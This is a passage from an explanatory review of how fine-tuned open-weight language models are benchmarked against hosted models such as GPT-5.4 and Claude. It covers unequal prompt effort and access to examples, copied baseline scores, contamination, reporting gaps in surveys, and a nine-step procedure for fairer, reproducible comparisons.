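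The two literary benchmarks show why the source of the labels matters. On biographical sentences labelled by humans, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.917 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.832. About 23% of the test sentences also appeared in the training data, but removing them hardly changed the lead, with scores of 0.903 and 0.820. The gap was much wider on sentences from novels, where the fine-tuned model scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324, but the reference labels for those sentences came from another language model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o sometimes departed from its instructions and used 90 labels outside the official list of 48. When Christou and Tsoumakas counted only the official labels, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.440 and the fine-tuned model to 0.757. Some of the remaining lead may exist because the fine-tuned model learned GPT-4o's labelling patterns.

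Format problems also lowered the hosted models' literary scores. About 13% of GPT-5.4's answers and 10% of Claude's did not match any allowed label, compared with 0.1% for the best fine-tuned model. Christou and Tsoumakas left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main comparison because it rarely produced a valid label. They limited the hosted models to 64 tokens of output, and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reasons before it answers, so the limit may have cut it off before it gave a label.

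### Reading comprehension with an optimised prompt

Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, put more work into the hosted models' prompt. They used SQuAD 2.0, in which a model answers a question from a short passage or declines if the passage doesn't contain the answer. In a pilot, they compared three human-written prompts with others that software had improved. They used the best one for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models that had not yet been fine-tuned. The prompt contained an instruction but no worked examples. They then fine-tuned the open models on 87,000 examples.

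On the same 10,000 questions, the models gave an exact match to a reference answer this often:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 90.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | Not fine-tuned |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | Not fine-tuned |

Exact match is even stricter than ROUGE-L. The scoring software ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, but marks an answer wrong for any other difference in wording. Claude missed 1,053 of the 4,990 questions that had an answer. It declined to answer 165 of those 1,053, and its answers to the other 888 were either worded differently or wrong.

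Sekharan and colleagues had another model, gpt-6-luna, rate how closely such answers matched the meaning of a reference answer. With partial credit for these answers, Claude's overall score rose to 92.8 and Gemini's to 91.7, which reversed their order. When the judge instead checked whether the passage supported an answer, both models scored about 98. Nobody checked the judge against human readers. The judge accepted about 90% of Claude's answers to questions that SQuAD classes as unanswerable, so either many of those classifications are wrong or it is lenient.

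The new scores don't cover the fine-tuned models, which limits the comparison. Llama 3.3 70B would still lead on the meaning-based measure, because a model's score on that measure can't be lower than its exact-match score, and Llama's exact-match score of 94.2 is already above Claude's 92.8. It is unknown how Claude would rank against the two smaller models on that measure. On support from the passage, even Llama 3.3 70B's lead is uncertain.

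Humans score 86.8% exact match on the benchmark's official leaderboard, about the same as the two hosted models. People who understand a passage still choose slightly different words from the reference answer. Part of the gain from 87% to 94% likely comes from learning which words SQuAD's annotators tended to select.

The paper's claim of a new record also relies on a copied score. Sekharan and colleagues compare their results on public validation questions with the leaderboard's best score, 90.9%, which another system achieved on a hidden test set. The comparison with Claude and Gemini does not have this problem.

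### A test designed to show equivalence

Developers often say that an open model "matches" a hosted one because they found no significant difference, which is weak evidence if the test was small. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) used a better design to compare GPT-5 with the open-weight model gemma4:26b on tool use. The study did no fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning helps.

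The researchers gave both models the same standing instructions, the same eight tools and no worked examples. The 30 tasks ranged from following a simple instruction to planning with many steps. Before the analysis, the researchers set 10 percentage points as the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. They then paired 270 runs by task, wording and run number, and accepted the models as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay between −10 and +10 points. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a deficit of 10 points or more and one to rule out a lead of that size.

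Gemma passed 60.0% of the runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. The interval for the gap ran from −4.0 to +5.1 points, so the models met the standard for equivalence overall. The results were less clear within each of the six difficulty levels, which had only 45 to 49 pairs each. On tasks with two linked steps, for example, Gemma trailed by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −24.4 to +6.7. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore do not claim that the models are equivalent on the three middle levels. On the hardest level, GPT-5 passed 10% of its runs and Gemma passed none.

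The 270 pairs behind the overall result cover only 30 tasks, with about nine runs each, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The interval applies to these tasks and would be wider for tool use in general. GPT-5's nine failures on the easiest level all came from one task, where it used technical terms missing from the marking software's keyword list. Counting those nine answers as correct would put GPT-5 ahead by 3 points overall, probably still within the margin.

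Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that a prompt change can help one model but not others. On one planning task, the small model ministral-3:8b did the work correctly but failed all five runs because it wrote its final decision as ordinary text instead of submitting it through a tool. With an added instruction to use the tool, it succeeded in all five runs. The instruction did not help the four other models they tried, including GPT-5.

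### Unequal access to task examples

The five comparisons gave the models very different amounts of help:

| Comparison | Hosted model | Work on its prompt | Examples for the hosted model | Examples for the other model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 mixed tasks (2024) | gpt-4-0613 | Little | None or one | Up to 40,000 in training | 224 of 310 fine-tuned models ahead |
| Medical exams (2023) | GPT-4, snapshot not given | A great deal | Five per question, from the training set | Parts of the benchmarks in training | GPT-4 ahead on eight of nine, level on one |
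| Relation extraction (2026) | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Little | None | Up to 200,000 in training | Best fine-tuned model ahead by 15 points |
| Questions about a passage (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Moderate | None | 87,000 in training | All three fine-tuned models ahead, by 1 to 8 points over Gemini |
| Tool use (2026) | GPT-5 | Little | None | None | Equivalent overall, within 10 points |

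The fine-tuned open models did better in the three comparisons where they had thousands of examples and the hosted model had at most one. In the medical comparison, where both models could use labelled questions, the hosted model did better. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that access to examples caused the results. But none of the three studies with fine-tuned open models tested how well the hosted model performed when given the same data.

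A company with 87,000 labelled examples could use them to fine-tune an open model, or it could add the most relevant ones to each prompt for a hosted model, as Medprompt does. SAGE-QA compares the fine-tuned model with a hosted model that uses none of the company's data, an option few companies with that much data would choose. For a company with no labelled data, the hosted model's score without examples is the relevant one, but the company cannot fine-tune a model for comparison until it pays someone to label data.

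We can't tell from these studies how much examples would have helped the hosted models. On MedQA, the full Medprompt method raised GPT-4's score almost 9 points above what it got with five fixed examples. The same gain would put Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly ahead of the best fine-tuned model on SQuAD 2.0 but leave GPT-5.4 behind on relation extraction. However, gains on one task may not carry over to another. Christou and Tsoumakas mention earlier research in which well-chosen examples improved relation extraction by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they gave GPT-5.4 no examples.

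### Where the fine-tuned models' advantage is well supported

The evidence favouring fine-tuned models is strongest for narrow tasks with fixed labels and plenty of training data. In relation extraction, fine-tuned models led on every general benchmark by margins unlikely to be due to chance, and an older kind of model with the same data also beat the hosted ones. LoRA Land reports similar results on tasks that did not use overlap scoring. The best fine-tuned models scored 89.9% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, against 80.3% for GPT-4, and 88.7% against 77.7% at recognising sentences with the same meaning. The marking software accepted several ways of writing a label, so format probably explains less of these gaps, though better prompts could still have narrowed them.

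It isn't clear how much data is enough. Zhao and colleagues found no significant link between the number of training examples and the benefit of fine-tuning. Their smallest training set had 635 examples of working out what a pronoun refers to. On the test for that task, which had only 71 questions, GPT-4 scored 93.0% and the best fine-tuned model scored 87.3%, a difference of four answers.

The evidence that fine-tuned open models have an advantage is weak for mathematics, where GPT-4's low score came from how it was set up, and for free text scored by word overlap. On broad tests, GPT-4 beat the best small models in LoRA Land by 18.5 points on MMLU (general knowledge) and 39.6 points on HumanEval (programming). Larger open models might do better, as Llama 3.3 70B did on SQuAD 2.0, but none of these studies fine-tuned a model of that size for programming or general knowledge.

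Most of the tests also drew their questions from the same datasets as the training examples. A fine-tuned model could therefore benefit from having learned the annotators' habits, the usual length of an answer and the kinds of text in the dataset. A company's own data may differ in all of these, and its list of labels may change. Christou and Tsoumakas did not test their specialised models outside the field the models were trained in, and make no claim about how well they would perform there.

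## Surveys of how papers report their comparisons

The cases described so far show what can go wrong in a comparison, but not how often. Several research groups have counted, across large numbers of papers, how often authors copy scores, re-run baselines and describe their tests in full.

### Copied scores in reports on open-weight models

Türkoğlu took the 40 technical reports from the documentation of the transformers library, Hugging Face's collection of model code. In November 2026 the library had 171 language-model architectures, and 91 of them linked to a total of 82 papers. Of these papers, 64 met the conditions, such as naming the model and dating from 2020 or later. Türkoğlu drew the 40 from these, sampling at random within each period.

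Language models then sorted the reports into categories:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report under the same instructions, and gave a quotation and page number for every answer.
2. A program searched the report for each quotation. If it found none, the answer dropped to the lowest category.
3. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled the disagreements, and the program checked its quotations as well.

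| Category | Authors copied comparison scores | Authors re-ran the compared models under one set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 reports | 8 reports |
| Mixed | 18 reports | 20 reports |
| No | 7 reports | 2 reports |
| Not reported | 11 reports | 10 reports |

The first two rows of the middle column count the 22 reports with copied scores. In 19 of these, the teams also re-ran some models, so readers have to work out which scores were copied and which came from re-runs. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, write that researchers usually re-score the competing models when they run their own. Türkoğlu's counts support a weaker version of this claim, since 28 of the 40 teams re-ran at least some competitors, but most of those 28 did not re-run all the competitors under one set-up.

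Copying was common throughout the period. Seven of the nine reports from 2020 to 2022 included copied scores, as did eight of the 14 from 2024 and five of the ten from 2025. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

The main weakness is that no human has checked the coding. The program confirms that a quotation appears in the report, but not that it supports the answer. Türkoğlu measured how well the first two models agreed with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

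κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed about copied scores for 82% of the reports, compared with about 33% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.73. Kappa for re-running was 0.77. This is fairly good agreement, but the models still disagreed on about seven reports for copying and six for re-running, and they may have made the same mistake on others. Three of the four reports marked "yes" for copying are also marked "mixed" for re-running, which would be contradictory if "yes" meant that every score was copied. The total of 22 is therefore more reliable than the split between "yes" and "mixed".

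Sampling error is modest because Türkoğlu covered 40 of the 64 eligible reports. The true share with copied scores among all 64 is probably between 45% and 65%. The result is harder to apply to other papers because the survey left out architectures with no linked paper and covers reports on new models, many of them trained from scratch, rather than papers about fine-tuning. The published coding also doesn't separate scores copied for hosted models from scores copied for open ones.

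### Different test samples in early papers on ChatGPT

In an older survey, *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues found 255 papers that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They judged 212 of these relevant, 142 of which were preprints. About 91% gave their prompts and about 53% linked to usable code or data. Only 40% of the peer-reviewed papers and 23% of the preprints identified the model by its version or the dates of the test.

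Of the 212 papers, 101 include no comparison of ChatGPT with an open model or older method. Another 88 compare scores from different samples of the test. Typically, researchers ran ChatGPT on a random sample to save money or effort, then compared the result with another model's score on the whole benchmark. Many samples had only 10 to 50 questions.

Balloccu and colleagues call such comparisons unfair. A random sample doesn't favour either model, but if it is small, the result depends heavily on chance. If the other method scores 50% on the whole benchmark and ChatGPT is tested on only ten questions, it would have to answer at least nine correctly for the difference to be statistically significant. Some papers also made the problem hard to notice by giving the size of the full benchmark at the start and the size of their own sample only in a footnote or appendix.

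The survey does not count how many of the competing scores were copied from earlier papers. Most of the papers it covers set out to evaluate ChatGPT, so they would have been more likely to copy the older method's score. Papers about fine-tuned models usually copy the hosted model's score instead.

### How contamination can favour either model

Balloccu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much benchmark data researchers had sent to OpenAI. In 90 of the papers, researchers had used the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy let the company train on conversations from the website but not on data sent through the API. Through the website, researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including almost all the samples in about half of those datasets. Use of the website fell quickly after OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API in March 2023.

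Balloccu and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could have used the 4.7 million samples, but outsiders don't know how many it did use. The estimate could be too high because, when a paper did not mention using a sample, they assumed that its authors had entered the whole dataset. About 94% of the samples came from datasets in which the authors did not separate test questions from training examples. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out unpublished experiments and counts only the largest exposure when several papers used the same dataset. Balloccu and colleagues did not measure whether any of this raised GPT-4's scores.

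A model can benefit even if users send questions without answers, since the prompts show what the task looks like and how to approach it. Some researchers also sent the correct answers, either as worked examples or when asking ChatGPT to mark other models' output.

A simple calculation shows how much contamination could matter. If a model has seen a share c of the test questions, and its accuracy on them is a₁ where it would otherwise have been a₀, its score rises by

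c × (a₁ − a₀)

A model that has seen 10% of the questions and gets 95% of those right instead of 70% gains 2.5 points overall, which would account for most of a 3-point lead.

Test data in the training set can raise the score of either model in a comparison. The provider of a hosted model keeps its training data secret and may train on what users type. The developers of a fine-tuned model may unknowingly train it on reworded test questions, like those in the LMSYS experiment, or start from a base model that was already trained on the benchmark, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably was.

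Training dates also affect comparisons with a copied score. If the proprietary model's training ended before people began discussing the benchmark online, its old score may be mostly free of contamination. A newer open model may have trained on several years of web pages containing the questions and their solutions, which would give it an advantage that neither developer intended. Retesting both models on the same questions would not remove this advantage, because the effect is in the new model's weights.

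For *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025) read 177 papers on language models from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Only 58 mentioned contamination as a threat to their results, although the share rose from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2025.

### How often papers give the version, date and temperature

Later surveys counted how many papers report the details another group would need to repeat a test. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) covered 286 papers from three leading conferences. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) covered 85 papers from the 2024 editions of two of those conferences, so the samples overlap. In medicine, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model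 studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies, and *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) examined 137 studies of chatbots that answer health questions. A dash means that the survey gives no comparable figure.

| Survey | Exact version | Date of use | Temperature | Full prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korn and colleagues, software engineering | 16% | – | 46% | 70% |
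| Angermeir and colleagues, software engineering | – | – | 34% | 59%, including templates |
| Suh and colleagues, radiology | 28% | 36% | 17%, including related settings | 41% |
| *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* | – | 39% | – | 68% |

Software engineering papers omit the exact model version more often than any other detail, yet 82% of the 89 conference reviewers whose answers Korn and colleagues analysed considered it essential. Korn and colleagues counted only dated snapshots as exact versions. This is strict for open-weight models, where the name and size may be enough to find the right files. But the two most common models in their sample were gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, for which the snapshot matters.

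There is some evidence that reporting has improved. Williams and colleagues found that the share of papers giving at least some of the settings used to generate answers rose from 31% of the 2023 papers to 58% of the 2025 papers. Part of this rise may come from researchers choosing different models. CodeBERT, an older model that analyses code but does not normally write text, appeared in 34% of the 2023 papers and 13% of the 2025 papers. Papers that use such a model may have no temperature setting to report.

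Radiology shows no such improvement. Researchers published a reporting checklist for language-model studies in July 2024, but 27% of radiology studies gave the exact model version before it and 29% after. The share that gave full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This is a weak test of the checklist because the later studies appeared within about five months of it, and many were probably already written when it came out. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a 2026 review of studies on planning cancer treatment, found that only three of 31 fully reported the temperature and other sampling settings.

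A detail missing from a paper may still be in its code. Angermeir and colleagues examined 18 papers whose published code seemed complete. The code set the temperature in 15 of them, but in ten of the 18, neither the paper nor the code specified a model snapshot.

The largest collection, analysed by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation Cards*, covers about 102,000 individual test results for 5,816 models, rather than papers. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and measure, and found no temperature setting recorded for 93.9% of the groups. Both the developer and an outside group had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. In these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside groups' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion of test logs, so some of the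 missing settings may have been available in the original source.

### Developers' scores compared with independent tests

Missing details would matter less if published scores usually agreed with independent ones. Epoch AI tested this on GPQA-Diamond, with one model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
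| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 points |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 points |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 points |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 points |

Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch AI used an outside group's score that Mistral had endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their results systematically.

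This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test could easily have missed small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a difference has to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Six of the seven developers' scores are slightly higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference for all seven is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1 point. The results are therefore consistent with no exaggeration, and also with an average exaggeration of 2 or 3 points.

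Epoch AI also simplified the statistics in two ways. It treated each published score as exact, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Its standard errors also seem to include uncertainty about the choice of questions, which makes a difference look less certain than it is, because both scores being compared come from the same 198 questions.

The result supports copying a developer's own score for a current model on a multiple-choice test like this one, but it gives much less support for copying a score that is several years old and comes from someone else's paper. Epoch AI cautions that the result may not apply to other benchmarks.

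Reuel and colleagues found much more disagreement. Their database had 181 groups of results, each containing scores from more than one organisation for the same model on the same measure. In 94 of these groups, scores differed by more than 5%. The groups are not a random sample, since organisations may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result. The 5% threshold also does not account for differences due to chance.

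Some disagreements between published scores are too large to be due to chance. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the collection of results behind that database, mentions that LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model, has two published MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%. The 15-point difference came from the evaluation harness.

### Whether a better baseline would change the result

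Counting copied scores or unreported temperature settings does not show whether a paper's conclusion is wrong. A copied score may be accurate, or it may be too high and make the new model look worse than it was. None of these language-model surveys re-ran the hosted baselines behind claims about fine-tuned open models, so they do not show how many of those claims would fail.

Angermeir and colleagues went further than most by trying to repeat experiments that used OpenAI's models. Of the 18 papers whose code seemed complete, they could run the code for only five, and they did not fully reproduce the results of any. The largest gap was in a study of translating code between programming languages, which reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully. In 15 new runs, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%. The study did not name its GPT-4 snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues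 used gpt-4-0613, and the cause of the gap is unknown. In a study of software for reading computer logs, 25 of 32 results fell within the range of the new runs and several others narrowly missed it.

One of the repeated experiments did change a conclusion. In the original experiment, adding information about a program's structure to the prompt helped language models summarise code. When Angermeir and colleagues tried this with a version of GPT-3.5 that may have been newer, the method still helped slightly for Java, but it did worse than the simpler prompt for Python and PHP.

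The clearest evidence on weak baselines comes from outside language modelling. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research on partial differential equations, which describe processes such as the flow of air or water. Conventional programs can solve these equations accurately but slowly, and researchers hope that machine learning can do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 articles they found claiming to beat a conventional method had used a weak baseline.

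They looked for two faults. Some authors compared a fast but rough machine-learning solution with a slow and very accurate conventional one, although the conventional program would also run faster at the lower accuracy. Others chose a conventional method that was much slower than the best available. Articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten articles. The conventional method won in seven, and machine learning still won in the other three, even though the original comparisons had been unfair. McGreivy and Hakim chose mainly well-known articles on simpler equations, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

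## How to make the comparison more reliable

Hosted models are awkward baselines because outsiders cannot inspect them, keep a copy or stop the provider from withdrawing them. Some researchers have concluded that nobody should be required to compare a new model with a hosted one.

### Whether hosted models should be baselines

In 2023 Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), proposed a rule that Willison quotes in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." Rogers argued that researchers cannot study closed models meaningfully. She did not want GPT-4 to become a universal baseline like BERT, an older open model from Google that many NLP papers used for some time as a standard point of comparison.

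The rule is narrower than the argument for it, because it would only stop reviewers from demanding a comparison with GPT-4. Authors could still include one.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review service for several leading NLP conferences, now takes a similar position. It tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the authors' claim, because of contamination and the general lack of information about such models. Authors can report a review that doesn't follow this advice. The service also tells reviewers that a paper's system doesn't have to beat the best existing one unless the paper claims state-of-the-art results.

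*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment by McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) in Nature Reviews Psychology, recommends that psychologists prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods. It discusses language models as research tools, so it supports a general preference for open models but doesn't establish which baselines a paper needs. The European Open Source AI Index notes that whenever a company retires a closed model, most recently Claude Opus 3, researchers call for it to stay available, and that keeping it available goes against the company's business interests.

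The case for hosted baselines is that many readers use hosted models and want to know whether a new model would serve them better. A comparison with another open model cannot show this. Also, if independent researchers stopped testing hosted models, only the developers' own scores would be left. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, complain that AI developers already "grade their own homework".

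Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models where possible, but they make exceptions. They think studies of how AI affects people should generally look at the systems people use. They also make an exception for hosted models used as baselines, which they liken to Google Translate. Researchers have long used it as an upper reference point for translation systems without knowing how it works.

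The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the right baseline depends on the claim. A paper about a new training method can rely on the base model and open rivals, and reviewers have little reason to ask for more. But a paper that claims to beat a hosted model needs that model as a baseline. Rogers's rule does not justify using an old copied score for it, because the rule is meant to exclude scores that nobody can reproduce.

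### A procedure in nine steps

Suppose that a research group has fine-tuned an open-weight model and wants to compare it with a hosted one that is still available.

1. Write down the question, the benchmarks and the smallest gap that would matter, before seeing any scores. Stoltz and colleagues warn that developers can pick the rivals and benchmarks that favour their own model, and a group that chooses its question afterwards can do the same.
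2. Test the base model as well. Its score shows what the fine-tuning added, and anyone can check it later, even if the hosted model has gone.
3. Run the hosted model on the same questions, with the same harness and scoring rule. Differences in the items or the marking then can't account for the gap.
4. Record the snapshot, the dates, the provider, the interface, the full prompt and every setting. Readers need these details to judge whether the score still applies to the model they use. A snapshot is a better choice than an alias.
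5. Give each model the same budget for improving its prompt, using questions outside the test set. A prompt that the group developed for its own model can easily be a poor one for the other.
6. Let the hosted model use the labelled examples too. The group can put some in the prompt, or fine-tune the hosted model if the provider allows it. Otherwise the comparison measures access to data as well as the models.
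7. Repeat the runs, and report the average and the spread. A single run may be a lucky one.
8. Compare the models question by question. A paired comparison is usually more precise than a comparison of totals, and it can use the same outputs.
9. Publish the prompts, the raw outputs and the mark for every question. Other groups can then correct a marking error or compare a later model with the same answers.

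A fair comparison sometimes needs different settings for each model. Running Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview at temperature zero hid a gain that appeared at the temperatures their developers recommended. A shared length limit can also put a reasoning model at a disadvantage. It is usually fairer to use the settings each developer recommends and report both sets. If the group also wants to compare the models under identical settings, it can report that as a second result.

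The last step is not always fully practical. Epoch AI publishes logs of many of its tests, including every exchange, the marking of each answer and the number of tokens. It blocks automated programs from reading them, to keep the questions out of training data. Copyright discussions have kept its logs for one mathematics benchmark offline, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows only the answers to ten public questions. A group that can't release full logs can still list the questions by number, with each model's mark. Others could then make a paired comparison, although they could not check the marking.

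### Equal effort on the prompts

A prompt-tuning budget has to be stated in numbers that readers can compare, such as 20 candidate prompts tested on 200 questions. "We optimised the prompts for all models" could mean an afternoon's work on one model and a month's work on the other. The flaws that ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to look for include badly tuned baselines, which covers badly tuned prompts, and reporting the best result from an unknown number of attempts.

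*A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) describes a method that makes the effort spent on improving prompts countable. The example task is to decide from a paper's title and abstract whether it belongs in a systematic review. Susnjak fixes the inclusion criteria, labels, output format and scoring rule in advance, and lets a program called GEPA change only the instructions around them. GEPA tests a prompt on labelled examples, then passes the mistakes to a larger model to generate better instructions. The search stops when it reaches a preset limit on the number of full evaluations.

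A comparison of two models can use different prompt wording for each, as long as the questions, permitted answers and scoring are the same for both. For a fine-tuned model, the prompts tried need to include one laid out like its training examples, since the model often handles that layout best.

Susnjak's results also show why a larger budget is not always better. Susnjak tested Qwen2.5-7B, using 59 papers to guide the search, 59 to choose between prompts and 1,076 for the final test. Each figure is an average over five random splits of the papers.

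| Search budget (full evaluations) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, starting prompt | 78.8% | 0.840 |
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.839 |
| 6 | 78.6% | 0.842 |
| 12 | 79.7% | 0.848 |
| 24 | 78.0% | 0.829 |

Susnjak suggests that the longest search may have fitted the prompt to peculiarities of the 59 papers used to choose it. That is plausible, but chance could explain the whole pattern. The 0.9-point accuracy gain at a budget of 12 has a standard error of about 0.9 points, if the five splits count as independent. The budget of 12 also stands out only because of its scores on the final test, so its lead is probably slightly overstated. The safest reading is that the search made no clear difference here. This is one reason to report each model's score with both a plain starting prompt and its tuned one.

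Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal benefit. A small model that often gives its answer in the wrong format may gain 10 points from a search, while a large one gains nothing. That result is fair if the goal is to compare how well each system can do with a given amount of work. It would be unfair to tune only the small model and describe the gain as an improvement in the model itself.

### Checking the harness against a known score

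A new harness may contain mistakes that lower one model's score more than the other's. The group can look for them by reproducing a known result before it tests anything new:

1. Choose an open-weight model with a published score on the same benchmark, from a source that gives the prompt, the worked examples, the settings and the scoring rule.
2. Run that model in the new harness under the published conditions.
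3. Compare the two scores, allowing only for variation between runs. Both tests use the same questions, so the error from sampling questions doesn't apply.
4. If the scores disagree, read a few dozen outputs and their marks before changing any settings.

Suppose the published score is 70% and the new harness gives 66%. If each score typically varies by 1 point from run to run, their difference typically varies by 1.4 points. A 4-point gap is nearly three times that, so the set-ups probably differ.

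Many such differences are in small details of the benchmark. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the widely used harness lm-eval, give several examples. Three HumanEval problems lack the example tests that the others have. On MMLU, some people average over all questions and others average the scores of the 57 subjects, which can change the result by several points. If a model gets 60% of 1,500 questions right in one subject and 90% of 100 in another, it scores 61.9% by the first method and 75% by the second.

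A score below chance is an obvious warning that the evaluation may be faulty. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. Its harness accepted only answers in the form "Answer: " followed by a letter, and the model often used another form.

It helps to check the harness against a hosted model's score as well as an open-weight model's. The hosted model uses a different interface and may phrase its answers differently, so a match with one open-weight model doesn't show that the harness works for both. Epoch AI's public logs include gpt-4-0613's results on GPQA-Diamond, so a group could compare its own prompts and marks with the logged ones, question by question.

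Sometimes nobody can explain why a measured score differs from the published one. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published GPQA-Diamond score of 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected a difference in settings but couldn't identify it, because organisations often don't report their prompt and temperature. A group in this position can report both figures and use its own only to compare models it ran in the same harness.

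The same kind of check can reveal a weak training procedure. Before comparing sets of training data in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested their procedure against models that Hugging Face had trained on two of the same datasets. Their models used less training data but scored higher on average, at 54.8% against 50.6% for one dataset and 56.7% against 54.1% for the other. A group that fine-tunes its own baselines could test them against a published fine-tuned model in the same way. Such a test might have caught the DeepSpeed bug sooner.

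### Re-testing a fixed set of questions

Months can pass between the main test and publication. The group can check the provider's model for drift during that time by re-running a small, fixed set of questions with the same prompt and settings. Where the provider returns log probabilities, comparing them over time can be a cheaper way to detect a change in the model, but it doesn't show whether the score has changed.

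About 200 questions drawn at random from the benchmark are enough to detect a large change in the model. If they were drawn only from questions the model got right the first time, the score would fall on the second test even if the model hadn't changed, because some of those right answers were lucky.

The group also needs to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, which it can do by running the set twice on the first day. Suppose 12 of the 200 marks differ between those two runs, and 40 differ a month later, with 30 correct answers lost and 10 gained. The score has fallen by 10 points. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. If the model had instead lost 20 correct answers and gained 20, the score would not have changed, but 40 changed marks, compared with 12 on the first day, would still suggest that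 the model now behaves differently.

If 10% of the marks differ between two dates, the standard error of the change in score is about 2.2 points, so the test would reliably detect only changes larger than about 4 points.

Re-running a saved open-weight model alongside the hosted model's re-test helps identify the source of a change. If the open-weight model's scores also change, the cause is probably in the harness. Spreading the hosted model's main runs over several days makes it less likely that a brief serving fault affects all of them. If the re-test shows a change, the group can repeat the full test and report the results from both dates separately, since an average of the old and new runs would not describe either version of the model.

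### When the old model is gone

When a proprietary model has been withdrawn, the best of the few imperfect options is a paired comparison with archived outputs. These can come from another group's archive, such as Epoch AI's logs.

Without an archive, the group can report every published score it finds, with the conditions of each test. For GPT-4 on HumanEval, those scores range from 67.0% to 88.4%. Phind's better model scored 69.5%, which is inside the range, so the published scores do not show which model was better. A score above the whole range would be stronger evidence that the fine-tuned model is better, but all the older tests may have used a plain prompt that lowered the proprietary model's scores.

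To help show how far the two set-ups differ, the group can run an open-weight model from the old paper in the new harness and compare the result with the old score. Luo and colleagues noticed the mismatch on MBPP in this way. A large shift means that the old scores are not comparable with the new ones. A small shift is less informative, because a change of prompt can leave one model's score unchanged and move another's by 20 points. For the same reason, subtracting the open model's shift from the hosted model's old score would not reliably correct it.

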